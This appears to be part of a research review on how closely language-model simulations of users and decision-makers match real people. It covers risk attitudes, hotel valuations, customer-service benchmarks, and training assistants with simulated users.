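A simulator can have the right attitude to risk and still be wrong about how reliably people act on it. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory, the standard account of how people's choices between gambles depart from expected value. It includes separate consistency parameters for gains and losses, which play the role of β in the noisy optimizer. The researchers restricted all parameters to between 0.01 and 1,000. These are the results when choosers saw the probabilities:

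| Parameter | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk (1 is neutral) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Weighting of probabilities (1 is undistorted) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Consistency for gains | 96 | 1,000 | 221 |
| Consistency for losses | 0.01 | 802 | 244 |

The first two rows are nearly identical, so by this measure GPT-5.1's preferences are close to people's. But it almost never chooses against those preferences, while people chose between losses practically at random. An observer who estimated β from simulated people like these would be overconfident about real people, for the reasons given earlier in the report.

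A more common version of prospect theory, with one consistency parameter and one loss-aversion parameter, fitted to the same choices, puts people's risk-attitude parameter at 0.04 and their probability-weighting parameter at 0.13. Under this version, people show extreme caution and severely distort probabilities, while the language models do neither. Both versions fit the data about equally well, which makes this a small practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Ge and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact values, but the broad contrast between reasoning and conversational models appears under both versions.

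### The wrong prices

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose hotel rooms for a user. Each model made 240 choices between two rooms that differed in price and six features. The researchers then fitted a formula that treats a room's value as a weighted sum of its price and features. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the willingness to pay for that feature. If a harbour view adds 1 to the value and each extra Hong Kong dollar subtracts 0.002, the view is worth 500 dollars.

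For comparison, they used prices that Masiero and colleagues had estimated in 2015 from people choosing rooms at a Hong Kong hotel. In Hong Kong dollars per night, some of the results were:

| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Hotel club access | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Free minibar with alcohol | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
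| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

All three models valued the view less than people did, and valued the club and the right to cancel more. The newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was closest to people on most features, but its implied price for free cancellation was still more than three times the human one. Reusens and colleagues treat the human prices as a reference point rather than the right answer, because the models were choosing for an unspecified user instead of playing a guest, and the human prices come from one hotel a decade earlier. But an assistant without information about its user has to rely on some estimate of what people value, and the models' prices show what that estimate was.

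Describing the user did not reliably help. For a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's choices implied that club access was worth 92,562 dollars a night, compared with 513 dollars for real business travellers. No room in the experiment cost more than 3,200 dollars. The estimate is so high because it is calculated by dividing by the weight on price, which was close to zero because price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices. For a student on a budget, Gemini picked the cheaper room every time, whereas real leisure travellers would have paid 411 dollars for club access.

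Examples of past behaviour sometimes worked better. Llama's choices for the student implied a price of −190 dollars for club access, as if the student would pay to avoid it. Adding three earlier choices in which the student took the cheaper room raised this to a more sensible 181 dollars. But for the business traveller, adding three earlier choices of expensive rooms mostly made the implied prices more extreme, and Gemini began to favour rooms because they cost more.

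### Influences that people do not share

The price of club access also depended on how much detail the prompt gave about it. The original description mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut those details, Llama's price fell from $1,874 to $864. People may also respond to an attractive description, but the researchers point out that a hotel could exploit this weakness in a booking assistant by writing a longer description.

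Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, simulated 561 people in the UK who had chosen between heating systems, levels of insulation work and ways of owning the equipment. The simulated people chose gas boilers less often than the real people did, and were more reluctant to keep their homes as they were. This happened under every prompt the researchers tried, and the bias was worst in GPT-3.5. They suggest that training taught the models to give socially desirable answers.

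This bias is a real example of the hypothetical pull described earlier, which affects a simulator but not people. If the simulator rarely chooses gas boilers, an observer who relies on it will infer that a real person who chooses one has unusual tastes, even though many people with ordinary tastes do so.

Language models can also infer a preference from a choice that gives almost no evidence of one. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, where Tenits and Tanas are currencies of equal value. Almost anyone would take the 12, so the choice is very weak evidence of which currency people like. A learner that modelled people as noisy optimizers with β = 1 would become only 57% confident that they like Tenits, if liking a currency is worth half a unit. Yet GPT-4o concluded in every written answer that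 people preferred the currency they had chosen. Both models then favoured that currency in their own choices, about as strongly as when they were told that people had given up money to get it.

This seems to conflict with GPT-4o's almost human inferences about sweets. One difference is that in the sweets task GPT-4o reasoned step by step and compared two choices at a time, whereas here it had to notice without help that the amounts explained the choice. GPT-4o may make an inference in one format but not in another.

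In a further experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih measured how much more weight the models gave to losses than to gains. GPT-4o's ratio was 1.09 when the prompt included nothing about the subject. It rose to 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of a review that put people's ratio at 1.96, and was 1.04 with the abstract of a review that put people's ratio at 1.07. The prompt said to use only the information provided, so some of the change came from following that instruction. Qwen2.5's ratio changed much less. When the prompt described a fictitious experiment instead, the effect was almost the same whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. A developer who adds a paragraph about human biases to a simulator's prompt might therefore be choosing the size of the bias without realizing it.

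It is uncertain how many of these results apply to today's models. Stronger models have since replaced even the newest ones in these studies, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tendency towards expected value has the best support because it has appeared in several generations of models from different companies. The estimates of risk aversion in four cities, the bias towards green heating and the mistake about currencies all come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

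### A case where simulated choices fitted better

The most favourable result comes from traffic research. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, used GPT-5 to simulate 3,000 travellers choosing between a steady route and a more variable one with the same average time. They fitted prospect theory to the simulated choices and used it to predict the choices of real people in an earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues. The total squared error was 0.0682, compared with 0.0812 for parameters that Xu and colleagues had estimated from real respondents and 0.1044 for a standard set from research on money.

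The best-fitting parameters for the simulated and real travellers were also similar. Loss aversion was 1.43 for the simulated travellers and 1.51 for the real ones, and the two groups were close in their sensitivity to the size of gains and losses. This result is useful to a planner who needs a rough model of commuters but has no survey.

However, Han and colleagues, rather than GPT-5, chose the simulated travellers' attitudes to risk. They wrote ten profiles by hand, such as a cautious retired worker who dislikes variable travel times and a video blogger who welcomes uncertainty. When both routes would arrive in time, the five cautious profiles took the steady route 90% of the time, the three neutral profiles 69%, and the two adventurous profiles never. With equal numbers of travellers for each profile, that averages 66%. A mix of three cautious, three neutral and four adventurous profiles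 would have averaged 48% and led to different parameters. The good fit therefore depends partly on choosing a sensible mix of profiles.

When both routes were likely to be late, most types switched towards the variable route, a pattern that was not simply written into their profiles. This matches prospect theory's claim that people take more risks to avoid losses, but a preference for punctuality could explain it more simply. In one of these cases, the steady route had no chance of arriving on time and the variable one had a 30% chance, so someone who just wanted to be punctual would pick the variable route without any bias. Han and colleagues explain their retired workers' choice this way.

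### Averages and individuals

Most of these comparisons concern groups. A transport planner needs to know how many people will take each route, but an assistant has to work out what one person wants. A simulator can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

Suppose 60 of 100 households choose a gas boiler and 40 choose a heat pump. A simulator that assigns 60 gas boilers and 40 heat pumps at random matches the totals exactly, but on average it predicts the choices of only 52% of households correctly. A simulator that predicts a gas boiler for every household is correct for 60% of them, but its totals are 100 gas boilers and no heat pumps.

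This happened in the heating survey. With no information about the respondent, DeepSeek-R1 predicted 47% of individual choices correctly, the most of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested. Random guessing among the three options would get 33%. But DeepSeek-R1's overall distribution of choices was the furthest from the real one, with a chi-square statistic (a measure of mismatch) of 275. Mistral, a much smaller model, predicted 41% of choices correctly and had a chi-square statistic of 123.

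Wang and colleagues then gave DeepSeek-R1 different kinds of information about each person:

| Information in the prompt | Choices predicted correctly | Mismatch with real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 275 |
| Household characteristics | 47% | 213 |
| Statements about attitudes | 43% | 217 |
| Earlier choices in the survey | 77% | 15 |
| All three | 72% | 21 |

Household characteristics did not help to predict people's choices, and stated attitudes made the predictions slightly worse. Earlier choices helped a great deal and also improved the totals, although a mismatch of 15 is still more than chance would explain. Some of the improvement probably comes from people repeating themselves, since someone who has already picked a gas boiler several times is likely to pick one again, and this can be predicted without knowing why they want one. The three other models gained much less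 from the same information and reached only about 50%.

Accuracy also varied with household income. When the prompt included all the information, DeepSeek-R1 predicted 72% of choices correctly for higher-income households and 63% for lower-income ones.

A digital twin is a simulator built from extensive data about one person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The twins matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In 2025, Peng, Gui and colleagues reported less encouraging results from 19 studies that compared people with twins built from their earlier survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's averaged only about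 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If 85 out of 100 people answer yes to a question, a twin that always predicts yes will be right for 85 of them, but it won't identify the other 15. A correlation measures only how well the twins capture differences between people. Those differences are what an assistant needs from a twin, since it could guess the majority's answer without one.

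### Training on people's choices

Training language models on people's actual choices is an obvious remedy if general text makes them too rational. Binz and Schulz did this with an early LLaMA model. With the extra training, the model's internal representations predicted choices between gambles better than traditional psychological models did, whereas they had predicted them poorly without it.

Binz, Akata and colleagues later applied the idea on a much larger scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), training a version of Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialized psychological models did in nearly every experiment. This is strong evidence that the excessive rationality of prompted models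 is not inherent to language models.

Critics dispute what Centaur's accuracy means. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people recall about seven. Other researchers removed or replaced the task instructions and found that Centaur still predicted choices well in some experiments, which suggests it relied partly on patterns in the sequence of answers rather than on what the task required.

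Results from a much smaller model are another reason for caution. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a network with about 10 million parameters only on a million sums, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. Its internal representations explained 70.8% of the variation in people's choices in choices13k, compared with 21.0% before training. The best version was trained on sums in which each probability and amount was as common as it is in everyday life.

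Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that some human biases could come from errors in calculating expected values. It also shows that a model can predict choices well with little information about people. Their network was not trained on any text about what people want, so its accuracy cannot come from an understanding of goals.

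## Conversations with real users compared with simulated ones

In a choice experiment, people pick from a short list, but an assistant usually has to work out what people want from what they write and what they leave out. Several research groups have compared people and simulators in the same conversations. None tested how well an assistant that relies on a simulator would work out what real people want, so the consequences for value learning can only be inferred.

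### The same tasks for people and simulators

The largest comparison is in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Zhou and colleagues gave these instructions to 451 people in the United States and to 31 language models. The people, in three separate groups, worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and then rated it.

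They summarized the results in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores:

- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- information pattern, meaning how much the customer reveals and how early
- clarification, which covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty
- reaction to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of approach
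- outcomes, meaning how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty
- ratings, meaning how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

The first four scores average many comparisons of the form

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

where M is how often the simulator does something and H is how often people do it. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's and 29.0% of people's, which gives only 7.

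| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
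| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

The first row compares the groups of people with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, almost 17 points below them.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Newer GPT models tended to score higher, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, well above the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four models that developers had fine-tuned to simulate users or behave like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes dropped the user role and introduced itself as a customer service agent. The agent completed fewer tasks with each of the four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability to follow complex instructions.

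The index is a rough measure. It detects most behaviours by matching words, so "instead" counts as a change of approach whether or not the agent has made a mistake.

### Customers who explain everything

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer answered the agent's questions in fragments, such as just a name and postcode, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said without being asked that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking. The person repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologized and asked the agent to add bags to that booking anyway.

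Such customers make the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

An assistant that expects users to state their preferences early could misread a real person who has not mentioned one yet. Suppose half of all customers care how they receive a refund, and only those customers ever mention it. They do so in their first message 90% of the time if they are simulated and 30% if they are real. When a first message does not mention refunds, an assistant that relies on the simulator will estimate a 9% chance that the customer cares. For real customers the chance is 41%, so the assistant should ask.

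Zhou and colleagues tried to correct such habits by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work.

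### Silence, thanks and promises

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by users simulated with GPT models. The real and simulated users all asked an assistant for help planning a trip, a meal, a gift or how to learn a skill.

| What the user did | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
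| Gave only negative feedback | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gave no feedback | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Wrote politely | 4.7% | 99.8% |

GPT-4o did the classifying, and its labels for feedback, promises and politeness agreed with manual checks at least 97% of the time. The differences are far too large for labelling errors to explain.

An assistant trained with simulated users learns how to interpret silence from when those users speak up. Suppose they always complain when dissatisfied and say nothing half the time when satisfied. The assistant will then take silence as proof of satisfaction. But if 70% of dissatisfied real users and 75% of satisfied ones say nothing, an assistant that starts with a 50% estimate that a user is satisfied should raise it to only 52% when the user is silent. A satisfaction score that counted every silent user as satisfied would be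 much too high.

The assistant can also make the opposite mistake. If simulated users always thank it when they are satisfied, it will take silence as a sign of failure and may change a plan that the person likes. Wang and colleagues' simulated users seem more likely to cause this mistake, since they almost always gave praise. They were silent in only about six conversations, so an assistant that practised with them would have almost no experience of silence, the most common human response.

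Thanks would also lose their value as evidence if a simulated user gave them whatever happened, because they would be equally likely whether the assistant did well or badly. But a real person's thanks may well be informative, because most people do not bother to give them. The same reasoning applies to promises to follow the advice.

### When users push back

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers pushed back less than people when something went wrong. Newer simulators often push back more than people, but for different reasons. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's. Huang then had each simulator write the user's next message and compared it with the real one.

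Among users who replied, real people pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, did so 27.1% of the time in both cases. Claude Opus 5.5, tested on a smaller sample, responded to disagreement about as strongly as people did. However, it pushed back far more often overall, after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less often than people did.

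Luna's reaction depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time when the assistant endorsed a correct belief and 58.1% of the time when it endorsed an incorrect one. Real users pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why the argument was wrong.

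Suppose an assistant endorses a user's belief that has an even chance of being correct, and the user replies without objecting. Based on these rates, the chance that the belief is correct rises to 67% if the user is Luna, but only to 51% if the user is a real person, because people seldom object when an assistant agrees with them. An assistant that learned from Luna would therefore take people's acceptance as evidence that it had its facts right, when they may share its mistake.

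Language models judged both the pushback and the correctness. The comparison of challenges with endorsements depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request. If all of these count as pushback, Luna responds to disagreement about as much as people do. Its much stronger reaction to incorrect statements remains under either definition.

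Showing Luna real users' replies from other conversations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement. Luna seems to have learned how people talk from these examples, but not when they object.

### Ratings that hardly vary

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations that people had rated. Its ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale for how human-like the agent seemed, and by 18% for the agent's overall quality. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

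Exaggerating every score by the same amount would do little harm if a developer only wanted to know which of two assistants is better. It would matter more if an assistant used the score to decide whether to stop working or ask another question.

Ratings that stay high whatever the assistant does are a more serious problem. In the planning conversations, 99.7% of simulated users gave the advice full marks for practicality, compared with 59% of people. Outside annotators who read the simulated conversations gave full marks to 83% of them, so the assistant's performance does not explain the near-perfect scores. Training on such ratings would do little to make an assistant's plans more practical.

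*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a simulated user wants a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. After the image tool failed, one agent still delivered image files and another supplied only prompts. The simulated user gave both similar approval. Someone inferring the user's goal from that approval would conclude that the user did not care about having the images.

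Replacing ratings with an automatic check creates other problems. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in exactly the right state. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may have failed some conversations that reached an acceptable alternative outcome, but a customer can also leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong order.

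### Which speakers a simulator resembles

A simulator that matches the average person may still be wrong about particular groups. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Each combination of age group and background had about 40 people, and each person did four of 18 tasks.

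The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty. Their calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users at each level. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
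| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages, the calibration error was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate was 11 points lower for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 19 points lower among people over 55. The differences in success between dialects were statistically significant, but those between countries were not. Because race and dialect went together in the American sample, the study cannot separate their effects.

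Some of the calibration error would have appeared even with a perfect simulator. The researchers set the difficulty levels by running each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, so the hardest tasks were those the agent failed all five times. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so the agent would probably do better on those tasks with any new customer. This effect cannot explain the differences between groups, because the tasks and simulated results were the same for every group.

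Simulated customers asked a question in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people overall and 4.3% for Nigerian participants. If an assistant learned from the simulator that confused customers ask questions, it might take a Nigerian customer's lack of questions as a sign that everything was clear. It would then check its understanding least often with Nigerian customers, even though they were the least likely to correct it.

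Simulated customers also made fewer mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. An assistant used to customers who state their wishes accurately could mistake a real customer's error for a preference, which the noisy-optimizer model was meant to prevent. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that a simulator should reproduce which interactions fail and how, as well as the overall success rate.

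That overall rate also depends on the simulator. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The choice of simulator can also affect an assistant trained on it.

Prompts that describe the user had mixed effects. Giving the simulator an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. Asking the simulator to be less polite helped with speakers of African American Vernacular English but made it slightly less accurate for speakers of Standard American English.

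### The range of human behaviour

A simulator can match the average user without reflecting how much users vary. For example, if half of users write two words per message and half write 18, a simulator that always writes ten words matches the average but doesn't write like any of the users.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared the whole distribution of real users' behavior with that of simulated users. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had a language model write down each user's goal. Each of 24 simulators then pursued the same goals with a new assistant. Another language model described how each real or simulated user made requests, responded, gave context and communicated, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

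The researchers measured how differently real and simulated users were spread over these clusters. Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Seven of their simulators also appear in the study by Zhou and colleagues:

| Simulator | Divergence in coding | Divergence in writing | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|---|
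| Real users | 0.028 | 0.020 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 | 61.7 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 | 0.533 | 62.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.343 | 0.537 | 67.8 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 | 62.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 | 64.6 |

Every simulator was far from real users, but the simulators ranked differently in the two studies. HumanLM-opinion had the lowest User-Sim Index of all 31 models, yet it nearly tied for first in coding here. UserLM-8B was the closest to real users in writing, but it had an advantage because its developers had trained it on WildChat.

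The difference probably comes partly from the tasks. A customer in τ-bench must pass on exact details from long instructions, which small fine-tuned models do badly, while the WildChat goals leave more room to behave naturally. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* found a similar trade-off, in which most fine-tuned simulators sounded more natural than prompted ones but covered less of the task. Even its best simulator, UserLM-2.0, trailed real conversations by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on coverage. A developer therefore cannot rely on a single fidelity score measured on a different kind of task.

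In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users who rejected solutions or asked for alternatives, but not those who wrote terse commands and treated the assistant purely as a tool. It also expressed greetings, enthusiasm and gratitude more often than real users do. An assistant trained with simulated users who were curt only when unhappy could mistake a busy person's normal style for dissatisfaction.

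Checking a conclusion with several simulators offers limited protection, because many of them behave alike. In 30% of pairwise comparisons between simulators, the divergence was below 0.10. Mixing simulators that behave differently helped a little. For example, choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence from real users in coding to 0.226, compared with 0.246 for the better of the two alone.

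### Whose goals the users had

The participants in both τ-bench studies were playing assigned roles. Someone told to return an air purifier does not own it and will not change their mind about keeping it. They may also give up sooner than a real customer, or tolerate mistakes that don't affect them. The people in the planning conversations described their own habits and could reject an unrealistic task, but they did not choose their tasks either. WildChat users had their own goals, but nobody recorded them, so the language model Mehri and colleagues used had to infer them from the conversation.

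*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones who were making decisions with their own money. An AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service had 2,790 conversations with customers, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the customer's profile and the conversation up to a certain point, then compared the simulator's next message with what the customer actually wrote.

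Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers considered the offer, compared with 75% of simulated ones. A developer who relied on this simulator would overestimate both how much people wanted the service and how well pressing them worked.

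Chen rated each message on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.40 higher than the real ones for customers who never paid, and 0.09 higher for those who did. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest cut the overall bias to about a fifth of its original size, but hardly changed the difference between the two groups. Chen concludes that prompting cannot fix the problem.

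This conclusion seems too strong, because the simulator did not know who would pay. Suppose that at some point in a conversation, half of customers resist and never buy, while the other half show interest and buy. A perfect simulator that sees only the conversation so far will resist half of the time in both groups, so it will seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers. Some of Chen's contrast would therefore appear even with a perfect simulator. The original simulator was too keen in both groups, so it did have an overall bias, but the new instruction removed most of it.

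## Assistants trained on simulated users and tested on real ones

Simulated users explain too much, say thank you too often and object at the wrong moments. How much these flaws matter depends on what an assistant learns from them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this by training copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then having 283 people compare the results.

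### Changing only the simulated user

Every assistant started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Each training conversation had a goal that a language model had summarized from a real WildChat conversation, such as making a text more concise. The simulated user saw the goal, but the assistant saw only the messages. After up to five exchanges, two other language models read the conversation and the goal, and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average of their scores was the reward. A training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

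Outside judges who knew the hidden goal assigned the reward, as in the method Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for chat assistants. The simulated user shaped the conversation but did not score it, so thanking the assistant for bad work did not directly increase the assistant's reward. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the simulated users' behaviour. It does not test whether an assistant could infer a reward function from that behaviour, because the judges already knew the goal.

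Suh and colleagues built four simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- **Basic role-play.** A prompt gives the model a goal and tells it to act as a user who is vague at first, makes little effort and sometimes makes mistakes.
- **Role-play with a real opening.** The first message comes from a real WildChat user, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas.** This adds a randomly chosen style to the real opening. For example, the user may be impatient, type carelessly or ask side questions.
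- **Fine-tuned.** The model also starts from a real opening, but further training on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations has taught it how users reply.

### What people preferred

Participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, with a topic they chose from a list. Two unnamed assistants answered each message side by side. The participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there for at least five turns. With ties counted as half a win, the results were:

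| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play vs original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with basic role-play raised the average score the judges gave the assistant from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, but people noticed no overall improvement. An assistant can therefore get much better at serving a simulated user without getting detectably better at serving real ones.

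People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator by a modest margin. They often described its replies as personal and attentive to the conversation, but it tended to lose when they wanted a short or strictly formatted reply. They often found the assistant trained with basic role-play thorough but stiff.

The human study cannot show that fine-tuning caused the difference, because the two simulators also differed in whether they generated their own opening messages or used real ones. Testing an assistant trained with either of the other role-playing simulators would have separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of the opening messages, but no participant used one.

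### Openings, personas and size

WildBench, an automatic test, does separate them. It consists of 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements for the assistant's next reply. A different set of language models judged whether each reply met the requirements.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate over original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
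| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Borrowing real openings raised the share of requirements met by 3 percentage points, and replacing role-play with fine-tuning while keeping the real openings raised it by another 4.9. Adding personas gained only 1.1 points, and the assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained without them, which is not a significant difference. Suh and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size. WildBench may somewhat favour the fine-tuned simulator because both draw on WildChat, although the simulator did not train on WildBench's conversations.

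The benefit of fine-tuning depended on the task. Compared with basic role-play, it raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing games and 10.2 in editing. It made no significant difference in mathematics or in coding and debugging. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in these subjects depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. The quality of a short story depends more on what the reader wants, so an assistant can learn more from a realistic user in tasks like creative writing.

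Making the role-playing simulators more capable had little effect. Replacing the persona simulator's model with the stronger Qwen3-32B raised the share of requirements met from 57.7% to 59.2%, and the new assistant won 52.3% of comparisons with the old one, which was not a significant difference. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of requirements. The assistants trained with the two smaller simulators were about equally good, so most of the gain came from the increase to 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues think a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical user, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the same human data.

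### Testing an assistant with unfamiliar simulators

Studies with people are expensive, so Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, based on later WildChat conversations with newer assistants. These are the judges' average scores, converted to a scale of 100:

| Test partner | Original assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
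|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants look equally good when tested with basic role-play, but they are almost 10 points apart when tested with the second fine-tuned simulator. A developer who tested an assistant only with its training partner would miss this difference, and Suh and colleagues note that earlier work usually tested assistants that way.

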